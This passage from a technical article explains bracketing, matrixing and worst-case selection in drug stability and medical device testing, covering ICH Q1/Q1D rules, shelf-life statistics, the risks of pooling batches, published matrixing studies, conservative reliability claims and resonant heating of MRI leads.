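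ICH adopted Q1 as a final guideline at its assembly in Prague on 17–18 November 2026, according to *ICH*, a news page from GMP-Verlag, a publisher specialising in drug manufacturing rules. RAPS reported that ICH published the final text on 26 November with several changes from the draft. A company planning a new bracketed study should therefore take its conditions from the final Annex 1, not the 2025 draft.

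When ICH adopts a guideline, it becomes what ICH calls a Step 4 guideline, ready for regulators to implement, as RAPS's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon* explains. Each regulator then brings it into force on its own schedule. Japan's regulator, the PMDA (2026), still had Q1D on its list of ICH guidelines at the end of July, before the Prague meeting. Until a regulator implements Q1, companies applying there still use that regulator's version of Q1D. If regulators implement Q1 as far apart as they did Q1D, when the FDA published its version five months after the European one took effect, a company selling the same tablet in several regions may have to justify one bracketed study under both Q1 and Q1D.

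## How does matrixing work, and what precision does it cost?

A company that uses matrixing tests all three tablet strengths, including the 75 mg strength that bracketing leaves out, but skips some of the scheduled tests for each. It doesn't have to decide which strength is the worst case or which are the extremes. Before the study starts, it draws up a timetable that spreads the skipped tests evenly, and it relies on statistics to fill in the missing results.

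The company still has to assume that the samples it tests represent the ones it skips. If it tests one batch at 3 and 9 months but not at 6, it infers the 6-month result from that batch's earlier and later results and from the other batches' results at 6 months.

### Counting the tests

The European Medicines Agency's text of Q1D has an example with two strengths, three batches of each and eight time points. A full design takes 2 × 3 × 8 = 48 tests. The table shows what ICH calls a "one-half reduction" of that design, with each test marked T.

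| Strength and batch | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 36 months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength 1, batch 1 | T | T | | T | T | | T | T | 6 |
| Strength 1, batch 2 | T | T | | T | T | T | | T | 6 |
| Strength 1, batch 3 | T | | T | | T | T | | T | 5 |
| Strength 2, batch 1 | T | | T | | T | | T | T | 5 |
| Strength 2, batch 2 | T | T | | T | T | T | | T | 6 |
| Strength 2, batch 3 | T | | T | | T | | T | T | 5 |

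This design keeps 33 of the 48 tests and omits 15, which is less than a third. The name "one-half reduction" makes sense only if we exclude the tests at 0, 12 and 36 months, which the company runs on every batch. The design omits half of the 30 tests at the other five time points. A "one-third reduction" omits 10 of those 30 and keeps 38 of the 48.

ICH's 171-test example covers a tablet with three strengths and three container sizes. The company assigns each of the 27 combinations to one of three schedules. The first schedule skips only the 3-month test, the second skips 6 and 18 months, and the third skips 9 and 24 months. Nine combinations follow each schedule, which gives 9 × (7 + 6 + 6) = 171 tests.

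The most reduced example also leaves out nine of the 27 combinations by dropping one of the three schedules from each batch, which leaves 6 × (7 + 6 + 6) = 114 tests. The table shows which batches remain.

| Bottle | 50 mg | 75 mg | 100 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 ml | Batches 1 and 3 | Batches 1 and 2 | Batches 2 and 3 |
| 100 ml | Batches 1 and 2 | Batches 2 and 3 | Batches 1 and 3 |
| 500 ml | Batches 2 and 3 | Batches 1 and 3 | Batches 1 and 2 |

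The matrixed study still covers all nine configurations, but with two batches of each instead of three. The bracketed study of the same tablet took 96 tests, only 18 fewer, and left five configurations untested.

### What a company may skip

ICH wants a matrixing design to be as balanced as possible, with every combination tested to the same extent. Perfect balance is often impossible. In the "one-half" design, each batch has five time points that the company may skip, and it skips about half of them. Because five is odd, some batches get six tests in total and others get five.

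Q1D requires the company to test every selected combination at the start and end of the study. If the company applies for approval before the study is finished, as companies often do, it should also test every combination at 12 months or at the last time point before the application. Each combination needs results from at least three time points in the first year, including the start. Accelerated studies also need at least three, including the first and last, so a six-month study with tests at 0, 3 and 6 months can't leave any out.

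The company needs a separate matrixing design for each storage condition. It also can't extend matrixing across the measured properties, for example by measuring water content in some samples and dissolution in the rest. But it may use a different matrix for each property if it can justify doing so.

ICH generally advises against bracketing strengths that contain different inactive ingredients, but it allows companies to matrix them if they have supporting data. This is reasonable because, if only the 75 mg tablet contains lactose, a matrixed study includes that tablet and might detect a problem caused by the lactose.

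ICH is stricter about variability. Matrixing is appropriate if earlier data on the product show only small variability. If variability is moderate, the company should justify the design statistically, by calculating how well the design can detect differences in degradation rates or how precisely it can estimate the shelf life. If variability is large, the company should not use matrixing.

### From test results to a shelf life

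The calculation is the same for full and reduced designs. The FDA's copy of the 2025 draft of Q1 describes the usual method, which starts by fitting a straight line to one batch's results. Suppose the company measures the drug remaining as a percentage of the labeled amount. The fitted line is a + b·t, where a is the starting amount, b is the change per month (negative here) and t is the time in months.

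The company can't simply read off where this line meets the specification, because the line is only an estimate. It calculates a lower 95% confidence limit for the average amount left at each time:

lower limit = a + b·t − k·s·√(1/n + (t − m)²/S)

Here n is the number of tests, s measures how far the results scatter around the line, and k is a multiplier from Student's t distribution that shrinks towards 1.64 as n grows. The average test time is m, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each test time and m. The shelf life is the earliest time at which the lower limit reaches the specification. For an impurity, which increases with time, the company uses the upper limit instead.

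Skipping tests affects only the last term. With fewer tests, 1/n and k are larger and S is smaller, so the confidence limit is further from the line and reaches the specification sooner.

A company usually has three batches. It first fits a separate line to each but estimates the scatter from all of them together. If every batch supports the shelf life the company wants to claim, it can stop there. If any batch does not, the company can test whether the batches are similar enough to pool, which means fitting a single line to all the data. It compares the slopes first and then the starting values.

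Each comparison produces a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the batches were identical. Researchers in many fields treat a difference as real when the p-value is below 0.05. The draft suggests a threshold of 0.25 for batches and the usual 0.05 for other factors, such as strength and container size. At 0.25, identical batches will appear different a quarter of the time, and the company may then have to accept a shorter shelf life than necessary, but the test is less likely to miss a real difference.

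### What the missing tests cost the company

A hypothetical tablet shows the size of the effect. It starts with 100% of the labelled amount of drug, loses 0.15 percentage points a month and must stay above 95%, so the average tablet reaches the limit after 33.3 months. Individual results scatter around this line by about 0.5 percentage points. The table compares a full design for three batches with the "one-half" design for strength 1, and assumes that the fitted line and the scatter are the same in every case.

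| Data used | Number of tests | Shelf life with one pooled line | Shelf life with a line for each batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full design, 36 months | 24 | 31.2 months | 29.7 months |
| "One-half" design, 36 months | 17 | 30.9 months | 29.2 months |
| Full design, first 12 months | 15 | 26.0 months | 22.4 months |
| "One-half" design, first 12 months | 11 | 25.6 months | 20.9 months |

With 36 months of data, the company skips seven of 24 tests and loses at most about two weeks of shelf life. The loss is small because the company never skips the tests at 0 and 36 months. These tests are furthest from the average test time, and together they contribute 68% of S in the full design. Q1D likewise says that a study that skips only time points can often detect differences in degradation rates about as well as a full one.

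The loss of shelf life is greater, at about a month and a half, if the company applies for approval after 12 months and can't pool its batches. If it can pool them, it may lose nothing, because the draft generally limits the shelf life in such cases to 12 months beyond the data, so both designs would get 24 months.

Leaving out whole combinations reduces precision more than leaving out time points. In the 114-test design, the 50 mg tablet in the 15 ml bottle has 13 tests instead of 24. With the same invented numbers and a pooled line, its estimated shelf life drops from 31.2 to 30.4 months. ICH considers this loss typical of designs that leave out combinations. If the company leaves out a configuration entirely and can't pool the others, it may be unable to estimate that configuration's shelf life.

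So far the errors are on the safe side. The missing data lead to an earlier expiry date, and the tablets would last a little past it. But the table also shows that pooling affects the expiry date more than matrixing does. A company that can pool its batches can set a date 1.5 to 4.7 months later, and having less data can make pooling easier.

### How missing tests can endanger patients

A company pools its data when a test fails to find a difference. That can happen because there is no difference or because the study was too small to detect one. ICH warns that a matrixing design that leaves out combinations may have too little power (the probability of detecting a real difference) and so may lead to incorrect pooling.

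Suppose the invented 50 mg tablet loses 0.15 points a month in the 15 ml bottle and 0.19 in the 100 ml bottle, where the average tablet falls below 95% after 26.3 months. A full design has 48 results for these two configurations, and the 114-test design has 25. If the company compares the two slopes at the 0.05 level, it will miss the difference about 14% of the time with the full design and about 37% of the time with the 114-test design.

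When the test misses the difference, the company pools the two bottles and fits a line with a slope of about −0.17. This gives a shelf life of about 27.5 months, by which time the average tablet in the 100 ml bottle has been below its specification for more than a month. A separate analysis would have given that bottle a shelf life of about 24.5 months. The confidence limit does not prevent the error, because it measures only the uncertainty in the pooled line, which describes neither bottle.

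This example compares only two configurations. An analysis of all nine would have more data on each bottle size and a better chance of detecting the difference. At a significance level of 0.25, the level used for batches, the matrixed comparison would miss the difference only about 11% of the time.

If the results in the same example scattered by 1 point instead of 0.5, the full design would miss the difference about two thirds of the time, and the matrixed design would miss it about four fifths of the time. This may be why ICH rules out matrixing for highly variable data. A company with such data needs more tests than a full design provides, so running fewer is hard to justify.

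### Comparing matrixed and full studies of real products

Researchers can estimate how much precision matrixing loses on a real product by taking a finished full study, deleting some of the results and recalculating the shelf life. In *Matrixing Designs for Shelf-Life Determination of Parenteral Drug Product* (2024), Pavčnik, Locatelli and colleagues, some of whom work at Sandoz, did this for three of the company's injectable drugs: pemetrexed, sugammadex and docetaxel. The full programme for pemetrexed had required 252 samples.

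For each drug, the researchers took the vial size that degraded fastest, which was the smallest in all three cases, and used long-term results from three batches, each tested seven times over 24 months. They always kept the tests at 0, 12 and 24 months and tried 28 ways of removing some of the others, leaving four, five or six tests per batch. The batches passed the pooling test at the 0.25 significance level, so each design produced one line or curve for all three batches. The researchers measured the typical gap between that line or curve and the one from the full data, and accepted a gap of up to 0.01 percentage points of impurity.

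The shelf lives hardly changed. The table shows the averages for straight lines fitted to 24 months of data.

| Tests per batch | Pemetrexed | Sugammadex | Docetaxel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (full design) | 33.4 months | 38.9 months | 28.4 months |
| 6 | 33.2 months | 38.8 months | 28.3 months |
| 5 | 33.1 months | 38.8 months | 28.3 months |
| 4 | 32.9 months | 38.8 months | 28.2 months |

With four tests per batch, the average gap between the straight lines exceeded the 0.01-point limit for all three drugs. Pavčnik and colleagues therefore recommended removing two of the seven tests, a reduction of about 30%. Three of their four designs with four tests per batch would also have broken ICH's first-year rule, because one batch was tested only at 0 and 12 months during that year.

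These figures do not measure the loss of precision, because the researchers calculated the shelf lives from the fitted lines alone, without the 95% confidence limit, which is where missing tests have most of their effect. The averages may also hide individual designs that did worse. Every reduced design used part of the full design's data, so the comparison shows how closely the reduced and full designs agree, not whether either predicted how later batches would age.

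The study's largest errors came from assuming a straight line. The main impurity in pemetrexed built up slowly for a year and then much faster. A straight line through the first 12 months of the full data gave a shelf life of 51.2 months, while a curve through all 24 months gave 27.7. By comparison, cutting pemetrexed from seven tests to four lost only half a month.

Matrixing can make this kind of error harder to notice. The first and last tests determine the slope of a straight line, but the tests in between show whether the trend is actually a curve. ICH's reassurance about skipping time points explicitly depends on a linear trend. For pemetrexed, the best design with five tests per batch skipped mostly first-year tests and kept more from the period when the impurity was rising fastest. A company would need to know the shape of the curve in advance to choose which tests to skip this way.

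Pavčnik and colleagues note in their review that earlier researchers mostly compared designs for solid medicines such as tablets. Those researchers disagreed about what makes a design good. Nordbrock (1992) recommended choosing the design with the most power among those of the same size, or the smallest design that reaches a required power. This addresses the danger of wrong pooling more directly than Chow's criterion, which compares how precisely each design estimates the expiry date and so addresses the cost to the company.

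DeWoody and Raghavarao (1997) looked for the designs that provide the most information per unit cost. They considered the same set of time-point combinations that the Sandoz study later used, and their best designs had five or six tests per batch instead of seven. The two studies reached similar recommendations for different kinds of medicine. But power and information per unit cost are calculated by assuming a statistical model, so they can't show whether that model suits a particular drug.

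### Using accelerated data to cut the study further

Matrixing must leave enough tests for every combination, which limits how many it can remove. Pavčnik, Bohanec and colleagues (2025) tried a more drastic reduction in *Use of Factorial Designs to Reduce Stability Studies for Parenteral Drug Products*. They used six months of accelerated data to find the conditions under which a drug degrades fastest, then kept only those conditions in the long-term study. This is worst-case selection rather than matrixing, and the accelerated experiment supports the choice of conditions.

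A factorial design tests every combination of two or more factors, so researchers can calculate the effect of each one. For pemetrexed, the factors were the batch, the size of the vial and whether it stood upright or upside down. To find the effect of vial size, the researchers subtracted the average impurity level in the small vials from the average in the large ones. The 40 ml and 4 ml vials differed by as much as 0.46 percentage points, nearly ten times the researchers' significance threshold of 0.048 points, so they dropped the 20 and 40 ml vials. They also dropped the upright position, although the effect of position was much smaller and mostly below the threshold.

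They did the same for sugammadex and for an injectable iron product. For sugammadex, the most important factor was which of two suppliers made the active ingredient. The table compares each product's smallest design with its full design. The error is the typical gap between the two fitted lines, in percentage points of impurity.

| Product | Combinations kept | Reduction | Shelf life, full to reduced | Error | Error limit |
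|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron product | 3 of 6 | 50% | 52.0 to 49.4 months | 0.004 | 0.02 |
| Pemetrexed | 3 of 18 | 83% | 31.9 to 29.8 months | 0.027 | 0.01 |
| Sugammadex | 3 of 24 | 87.5% | 37.5 to 35.4 months | 0.017 | 0.01 |

All three shelf lives became two to three months shorter, as expected from a study that keeps the least stable samples, and a shorter shelf life is safer for patients. But the two largest reductions exceeded the researchers' own error limit, and pemetrexed's was almost three times the limit. Pavčnik and colleagues still considered both acceptable, partly because they had fitted straight lines to drugs that don't degrade linearly.

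The researchers partly checked the method by choosing the worst combination from samples stored at 40 °C and comparing it with results from samples stored at 25 °C for two years. For all three products, the predicted combination had the highest level of the impurity. However, they did not try the method on new batches or on a product whose long-term results were still unknown. Pemetrexed and sugammadex were also in the 2024 study, so the two papers together cover only four products.

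The iron product also shows that batches can pass the pooling test and still differ. In the accelerated data, batch 3 differed from the other two by about 0.15 points, well above the 0.02 threshold for a significant effect. It also degraded fastest in long-term storage. Yet the long-term data passed the pooling test at the 0.25 level, so the shelf life of 52.0 months comes from a single line through all three batches. The difference may be too small to matter in practice.

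### What changes under the new Q1

The 2025 draft of Q1 keeps almost the same definitions and examples for bracketing and matrixing but loosens several of the conditions for matrixing, although Pavčnik and colleagues saw no significant changes to either method. In the FDA's copy, Annex 1 still requires tests of every selected combination at the start and end of the study, but no longer at 12 months or at the last time point before the application. The examples still include a full set at 12 months. The company can also use fewer than three time points in the first year if it justifies this.

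Those changes could matter most to a company that applies for approval early. In the invented example, when the company had only 12 months of data, the "one-half" design shortened the shelf life by up to a month and a half, even though every batch was tested at month 12. Skipping some of those tests would make S smaller and shorten the shelf life further.

The draft keeps the ban on matrixing for highly variable data but drops the separate requirement to justify a design statistically when variability is moderate. It also replaces the claim that a study skipping only time points is often about as good as a full design with a more cautious one, that a company may use such a study to detect differences and set a reliable shelf life, assuming a linear trend. Matrixing now explicitly covers biological products with different concentrations and fill volumes.

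Annex 1 also describes a broader kind of reduction, based on what the company knows about its product. With enough evidence, a company could stop measuring a property that doesn't change in storage, or remove time points that don't help show the trend. In one example, the company drops the 9- and 18-month tests from a follow-up study of a tablet. This is closer to the factorial method, though the draft does not mention factorial analysis as a way to choose samples. The wording of all these conditions may change in the final guideline.

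The 0.25 level for batches was already in ICH's earlier guidance, from which the Sandoz researchers took it. The draft's section on data evaluation includes two safeguards against careless pooling. The company should choose and justify its method for combining batches in advance, so that it can't look for a test that gives the answer it wants. It should also have both scientific grounds and a statistical test for combining data from different strengths or containers. In the invented example, the company would have to explain why a tablet should age at the same rate in both bottles. Measuring how much moisture reaches each tablet might reveal the difference that the pooling test missed.

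## What justifies testing only the worst case?

A company that sells 25 balloon sizes but tests only one has to use that size's results to support a claim about all 25. With worst-case selection, this takes two lines of algebra that hold for any product, plus the assumption that, for this product, no other size is more likely to fail than the one tested. If that assumption is wrong, the company can easily pass its test and still sell a size that fails most of the time.

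### From one size to every size

The failure rate in use is Σ w_i·p_i, where configuration i has a share w_i of use and fails at rate p_i. Let p* be the failure rate of the tested configuration. The worst-case assumption is then that p_i ≤ p* for every i. Replacing each p_i with p* can only make the sum larger or leave it the same, and because the shares add up to 1, the new sum is simply p*:

Σ w_i·p_i ≤ Σ w_i·p* = p*

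Any ceiling on p* is therefore also a ceiling on the failure rate in use. After 59 passes, that ceiling is 4.95%, as before.

The ceiling doesn't depend on the shares, so the company doesn't need to know the operational profile. Suppose the worst size fails 4% of the time and all the others 1%. A hospital that buys only the worst size has a failure rate of 4%, and one that uses it for a tenth of its patients has a rate of 1.3%. Both rates are under the ceiling and would stay there if the hospitals changed what they bought. The ceiling also applies to each size separately, so it covers a patient who needs a size that hospitals rarely buy.

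The drawback of testing only the worst case is that one weak size can keep the whole family from passing. A size that fails 4% of the time meets a requirement of at most 5% failures, but it has only a 9% chance of passing 59 tests in a row. The company may have to redesign that size or test many more units of it, even if few people buy it.

Software engineers use a similar assumption. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes earlier work on systems that replace an older system or move to a new environment. If the evidence suggests that a system is "no worse" in the new situation than in the old, an assessor can use that to support a conservative claim about its reliability. As with the balloons, the assessor needs to know which of the two is worse but doesn't need to know by how much.

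### Drawing the same 59 units at random

The company could instead draw its 59 units at random across the 25 sizes, each equally common. If one size always failed and the others never did, this test would still pass about 9% of the time. The resulting ceiling of 4.95% would apply only to the average failure rate across sizes, while a patient who got the bad size would have a device that always fails.

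To show that every size fails less than 5% of the time, the company would need a much larger random sample. A size that makes up 4% of the units and fails 5% of the time adds only 0.2 percentage points to the average failure rate. The company would therefore have to show that the average is below 0.2%, which takes 1,497 passes, more than the 1,475 needed to test 59 units of each size separately. Under its assumption, the worst-case test supports the same claim with 59 units, which saves more than 1,400 catheters.

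The random sample makes a weaker claim, but it works even if nobody has any idea which size is bad.

### What a wrong choice costs

Suppose the company tests a size that fails 1% of the time. An untested size, which makes up 10% of use, fails 60% of the time because of a flaw nobody thought of. All the other sizes fail 1% of the time. The overall failure rate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 60% = 6.9%

The company's 59 tests all pass with probability 0.99^59, or about 55%. When they do, the company claims that every size fails less than 5% of the time, even though about one device in 14 fails in use. If the company had drawn 59 units at random from what hospitals buy, all of them would have passed only 1.5% of the time.

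The results of the worst-case test don't show that the company chose the wrong size, because they correctly describe the size it tested. The mistake also makes a pass more likely, since the chosen size is easier. If that size failed only 0.1% of the time, the test would pass 94% of the time. A company that expected trouble from its worst case and found none may conclude that the design is good.

### How much doubt can a company afford?

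Engineers are rarely certain that they have picked the worst size. Suppose some size really does fail more than 5% of the time, and there is a 10% chance that the company tested a different one. If it picked the right size, the test gives a false pass at most 5% of the time. If it picked the wrong size, the test may have almost no chance of revealing the problem, so the false-pass rate could be close to 100%. Together these give

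0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 100% = 14.5%

The company thinks its risk is 5%, but it could be almost three times as high. The next table repeats the calculation for other levels of doubt. The last column shows how many units of the chosen size the company would have to test without a failure to bring the total risk back to 5%.

| Chance that the company picked the wrong size | Highest chance of a false pass | Units needed to bring it down to 5% |
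|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 59 |
| 1% | 6.0% | 63 |
| 3% | 7.9% | 76 |
| 4% | 8.8% | 89 |
| 5% | 9.8% | No number is enough |
| 10% | 14.5% | No number is enough |

Testing a few extra units can make up for a little doubt. But once the doubt reaches 5%, testing more units of the same size can't bring the total down to 5%. With 10% doubt, going from 59 units to 90 lowers the total from 14.5% to 10.9%, and testing a thousand units would still leave it at 10%.

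More testing can make up for doubt about the worst case when the engineers can put a limit on how wrong they might be. For example, they may not be sure they have found the worst size, but they may be sure that no other size fails more than twice as often as the one they tested. The ceiling for the other sizes is then twice the ceiling for the tested one, or 9.9% after 59 passes. With 119 passes, it falls below 5%.

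Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, derive a formula of the same form for safety-critical software. They imagine an expert who believes, with doubt x, that a system's probability of failure is below y. The most pessimistic reading is that the system fails with probability y if the expert is right and always fails if the expert is wrong. The probability that it fails the next time someone needs it is then at most

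(1 − x)·y + x = x + y − x·y

With x = 10% and y = 5%, the result is again 14.5%, although y is a failure rate here and was the chance of a false pass in the balloon example.

The formula also shows why claiming less than the evidence seems to support may not be enough. Bishop and colleagues describe the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 for the software meant to shut the reactor down safely. At one stage the reasoning seemed to be that people were reasonably confident of 1 in 10,000, so they could safely treat 1 in 1,000 as the true figure. According to the formula, an expert would need to be 99.91% confident in the 1 in 10,000 figure to do this, which is much more than reasonable confidence.

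Bishop and colleagues separate doubt about the assumptions behind a test from doubt due to limited testing. If a system handles 4,602 demands without a failure, testers can claim with 99% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. The claim assumes that they would notice every failure and that the test cases match actual use. More tests of the same kind strengthen the claim only if those assumptions are true.

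If the tests match actual use, even a few can remove much of an expert's initial doubt. In one example, an expert is 99% confident that the failure probability is below 0.05%. Before any testing, the formula gives a bound of 1.05%. After 50 representative demands without a failure, the bound falls to 0.057%. Testing more balloons of the size the company has already tested would not have this effect, because they don't represent what hospitals use.

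### When the ends can stand for the middle

Bracketing replaces the worst-case assumption with a condition on everything between the two ends of a range. Let f(x) be the performance of the version at level x of a design factor, such as its shelf life or its safety factor, with higher values being better. If the ends are a and b, the condition is

f(x) ≥ the lower of f(a) and f(b), for every x between a and b

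In other words, performance between the extremes never drops below its level at the worse extreme. It can rise steadily, fall steadily, peak in the middle, or fluctuate slightly within that limit.

The invented balloons from the burst example meet this condition, because hoop stress at the rated pressure falls steadily from the 3 mm balloon to the 7 mm one. If the factory made the 5 mm balloon on a different machine and its wall came out at 0.015 mm instead of 0.020 mm, its stress would rise from 165 to about 220 MPa. That is above the 3 mm balloon's 182 MPa, so the size closest to bursting would be in the middle of the range. ASTM gives manufacturing differences between sizes as one reason the actual worst size may not be the theoretical one.

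With two factors, the company tests the four corners. These are enough if there is no dip along either factor when the other stays fixed. For example, the 5 × 30 mm balloon is in the middle of the catheter family. Because there is no dip along the diameter, it performs at least as well as the worse of the 3 × 30 and 7 × 30 mm balloons. Because there is no dip along the length, each of those two performs at least as well as the worse of the 10 and 50 mm long balloons of the same diameter, which are both corners. So the 5 × 30 mm balloon can't be worse than the worst corner.

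The proof uses the diameter condition at a length of 30 mm, which is inside the grid. Engineers who checked the effect of diameter only on the shortest and longest balloons would still have to argue that the effect has no dip at 30 mm.

This also explains ICH's warning about containers where both size and fill vary. In the earlier moisture example, protection did not dip at intermediate values when only size or only fill changed. But the 100 ml bottle with 60 tablets gave less protection than both the 15 ml bottle with 30 and the 500 ml bottle with 500.

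The reason is that the company's three bottles lie along a path on which size and fill increase together, and the no-dip condition for each factor alone doesn't rule out a dip along that path. Testing the corners of a grid of sizes and fills would have required two bottles the company doesn't sell: a 500 ml bottle with only 30 tablets, each of which would absorb about 25 mg of water in 36 months, and a 15 ml bottle with 500 tablets, which wouldn't fit.

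### What matrixing assumes instead

Bracketing can handle some complications that cause trouble for matrixing, such as interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. For example, making a balloon longer might weaken it if it is narrow but strengthen it if it is wide. Testing the four combinations of extreme length and width still finds the weakest balloon, as long as strength doesn't dip at intermediate lengths or widths.

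In matrixing, the company has to predict the results it skipped from the ones it has, and a large interaction can spoil the prediction. In the 114-test design, the company doesn't test batch 3 of the 50 mg tablet in the 100 ml bottle. It does test that batch in the 15 ml bottle, and it tests batch 1 in both. Suppose these are the monthly losses of the drug, in percentage points:

| 50 mg tablet | 15 ml bottle | 100 ml bottle |
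|---|---|---|
| Batch 1 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Batch 3 | 0.12 | Not tested |

Batch 1 loses an extra 0.04 points a month in the larger bottle. If the bottle has the same effect on every batch, batch 3 should lose 0.16 points a month there and take about 31 months to fall from 100% to the 95% limit. But batch 3 may have a thinner coating that makes it more sensitive to moisture. If it loses 0.24 points a month in the larger bottle, it will reach the limit after about 21 months. The company has no samples of batch 3 in the larger bottle, so its tests would not reveal the difference.

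Matrixing therefore works if the interactions are small or if the company has enough data to estimate them. For a full design, the FDA's copy of the 2025 draft of Q1 has the company start with a model that includes every factor and interaction. The company then tests the most complicated interactions first, the simpler ones next, and the effects of individual factors last. It can generally leave out the complicated interactions if it can justify that they are very small.

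Checking for interactions is harder in a reduced design, which may have too little power to detect some of them, even though this kind of design depends most on interactions being small. According to the 2025 draft, a company may be able to reduce the risk with supporting stability data.

The table compares what a company has to assume under each of the three methods.

| Method | Main assumption | What would make it fail |
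|---|---|---|
| Worst-case selection | No other configuration fails more often than the tested one | Any untested configuration that is worse |
| Bracketing | Performance has no dip between the extremes | An untested configuration in the middle that is worse than every extreme |
| Matrixing | Interactions are small, or the data are good enough to estimate them | A skipped combination that behaves differently from what the others suggest |

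A product may suit bracketing but not matrixing, or the reverse. Matrixing might detect the lactose problem in the earlier tablet example, but bracketing would miss it. If the tablets change steadily with strength but the bottle affects each strength differently, the corners of a bracket will still include the worst case, but a matrixed analysis that ignores this interaction may give the wrong shelf life. The European Medicines Agency's text of Q1D notes that the two methods rest on different principles and calls for careful scientific justification before combining them. A company that tests only the corners and then skips some batches at each corner needs the assumptions of both methods to hold.

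A full design needs neither. For a drug with two strengths and four container sizes, the draft describes calculating eight separate shelf lives and using the shortest for the whole product. The company still relies on a worst case, but identifies it from the data.

### Is engineering knowledge better than a small random sample?

Many engineers would object to the comparison with random sampling. They know that a larger balloon on the same shaft takes longer to empty. Drawing 59 catheters at random makes no use of that knowledge and yields only two or three of each size, too few to learn much about any one size. These engineers would argue for testing all 59 units where the problem is most likely to be.

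Deming (1975), in *On Probability As a Basis For Action*, provides some support for this view. Deming, a statistician who advised manufacturers on quality, distinguished between two kinds of study. An enumerative study describes a particular set of things, for example by counting the defective units in a shipment. Checking every unit would give the full count, apart from errors in the checking. An analytic study guides a decision about a process, such as which variety of wheat to plant next year. Even complete data on this year's harvest would not settle that decision, because next year's soil and weather will be different.

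For analytic studies, Deming thought a random sample of everything could be a poor choice. If researchers compared two farming treatments on plots drawn at random from all the arable land in the world, they would learn the average difference but not which soils suited which treatment. He thought it wiser to start with very different climates, or with the extremes of a disease's severity. He also quoted the statistician Koller on the heart drug strophanthin. Patients who had already taken digitalis responded badly to it, and Koller thought it more important to discover such a group than to estimate the average effect on all patients.

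This fits worst-case testing well, since a device maker also cares about the one size that might be dangerous. But Deming thought much less of hand-picked samples in enumerative studies. He wrote that if someone uses one to estimate how often a type of error occurs in a set of accounts, the result is worth no more than the reputation of the person who signs the report. That person can only use judgement to set limits on how far off the estimate might be.

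A claim that at least 95% of units pass is about a rate. Worst-case testing partly avoids Deming's criticism because the company can draw units at random within the chosen size and calculate a proper confidence limit for that size. The company then uses judgement to extend that limit to the other 24 sizes, and the 95% doesn't cover that step.

Deming also wrote that only knowledge of the subject, not any statistical method, can extend results beyond the range of conditions studied. An airline had told him that its new aircraft would have undergone 1,250 hours of thorough testing "under all conditions" before entering service. Past tests could not have covered every future condition, so he resolved to make the experts on his projects state in advance the range of stresses they would test, and to explain that the results were valid only within that range. He also did not think that studying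 the extremes was always enough. As an example of a harmful omission, he cited a newspaper report that routine drug testing left out the middle of pregnancy, which may be as vulnerable to outside agents as the early part.

How reliably the engineers must pick the bad size depends on how common that size is. In the earlier example, one size in the family fails 60% of the time and the others 1%. If the engineers test 59 units of the bad size, they are practically certain to find the problem. If they test 59 units of another size, they miss it 55% of the time. The table shows how often they must pick the bad size for their test to do as well as a test of 59 units drawn at random from what hospitals buy.

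| Bad size's share of use | Failure rate in use | Chance that 59 random units all pass | How often engineers must pick the bad size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.9% | 1.5% | 97% |
| 4% | 3.4% | 13% | 76% |
| 2% | 2.2% | 27% | 51% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 39% | 30% |

So the engineers are right about rare sizes. If the bad size makes up 1% of use, they only have to find it 30% of the time to match the random sample, and someone picking one of the 25 sizes blindly would find it 4% of the time. But if the bad size is a popular one, it is hard to do better than the random sample. These figures slightly overstate how well the random sample does, because some of the failures it finds would come from the good sizes and might not lead anyone to the bad one.

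ASTM's guidance on choosing sizes includes no figure for how often engineers choose correctly, and their accuracy probably varies a lot with the type of knowledge they use. The link between a balloon's volume and its deflation time comes from simple physics, and engineers can check it with a few measurements. Judging which of two complicated surgical instruments is harder to clean is much less certain. Even good physics may explain only part of a device's behavior, so ASTM suggests using past failures to judge whether anything else should affect the choice of size.

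A company can also check the engineers' choice with a small random sample. Suppose it tests 59 units of the size they picked and 22 more drawn at random from what hospitals buy. If the engineers overlooked a size that makes up 10% of use and fails 60% of the time, the random sample has about a 74% chance of including a unit of that size that fails. If that size makes up only 1% of use, the chance is about 12%, so the company is still relying almost entirely on its engineers' judgment.

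## When has the chosen worst case not been the worst?

Measurements on real implants have shown that an engineer's choice of worst case can be wrong in several ways. In the clearest example, a metal implant of medium length can heat up more in an MRI scanner than both a shorter and a longer one.

### Why a medium-length wire can be the hottest

An MRI scanner sends radio waves into the patient, and a long piece of metal picks them up like an antenna. The resulting currents heat the tissue around the ends of the metal. According to *Safety of MRI in patients with retained cardiac leads*, laboratory tests have produced temperature rises of up to 30 °C at the tips of abandoned leads, the wires that doctors sometimes leave in the body when they remove a pacemaker.

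A longer wire picks up more energy, so at first the heating increases with length. But the currents from different parts of the wire take time to reach its tip. Once the wire is longer than about half a wavelength, some arrive out of step with the others and partly cancel them. Engineers call the length that heats the most the resonant length. It depends on the strength of the scanner's magnet, measured in tesla (T), because scanners with stronger magnets use radio waves with a shorter wavelength.

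Bardwell Speltz, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling and measurement of lead tip heating and resonant length*, tested 15 insulated wires from 2.4 to 50.8 cm long in a tank of salty gel that conducts electricity about as well as the body. The heating peaked at a length of about 45 cm in a 1.5 T scanner and about 21 cm in a 3 T scanner. They set the power high enough to heat the worst wire by about 50 °C, so the temperatures don't apply to patients, but the comparison between lengths is still useful. The simplest of their formulas is

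temperature rise ∝ 1 + e^(−2ad) − 2·e^(−ad)·cos(kd)

Here d is the length of the wire, k is 2π divided by the wavelength along the wire, and a is how quickly the current dies away. The next table applies the formula with their values of k and a (6.75 and 0.68 per metre at 1.5 T, 12.87 and 1.66 per metre at 3 T). Each column shows heating as a percentage of the peak in that scanner.

| Wire length | 1.5 T | 3 T |
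|---|---|---|
| 2.4 cm | 1% | 3% |
| 13 cm | 22% | 65% |
| 23 cm | 56% | 100% |
| 26 cm | 67% | 96% |
| 44 cm | 100% | 16% |
| 50.8 cm | 95% | 13% |

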